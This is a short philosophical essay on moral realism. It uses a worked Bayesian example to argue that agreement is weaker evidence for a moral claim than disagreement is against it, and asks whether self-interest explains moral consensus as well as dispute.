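Agreement can raise our confidence in a moral claim by less than a failure to agree would lower it. Suppose we are 50% confident in a claim, and people would agree on it with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.90 if it were false. Agreement raises our confidence to 51%, while failure to agree lowers it to 33%. When we expect people to agree whether or not a claim is true, agreement is weak evidence for it and dissent is much stronger evidence against it.

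It is less obvious what symmetry requires of arguments about realism, because agreement comes in degrees. Someone could consistently hold that realism predicts moderate agreement, with most people right about easy questions and divided on hard ones. Total agreement and total disagreement would then both count against realism, but moderate agreement would have to count in its favour. Critics of realism can't treat every amount of agreement as evidence against it.

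Realists should also check whether the factors they blame for moral disagreement could produce agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several of their explanations for disagreement that are compatible with moral truth, including self-interest, prejudice and mistaken beliefs about non-moral facts. These are often plausible. But a realist who discounts a dispute about taxes because the rich are protecting their money should also ask whether self-interest explains why nearly everyone condemns theft, since anyone who owns something benefits from a rule against it.
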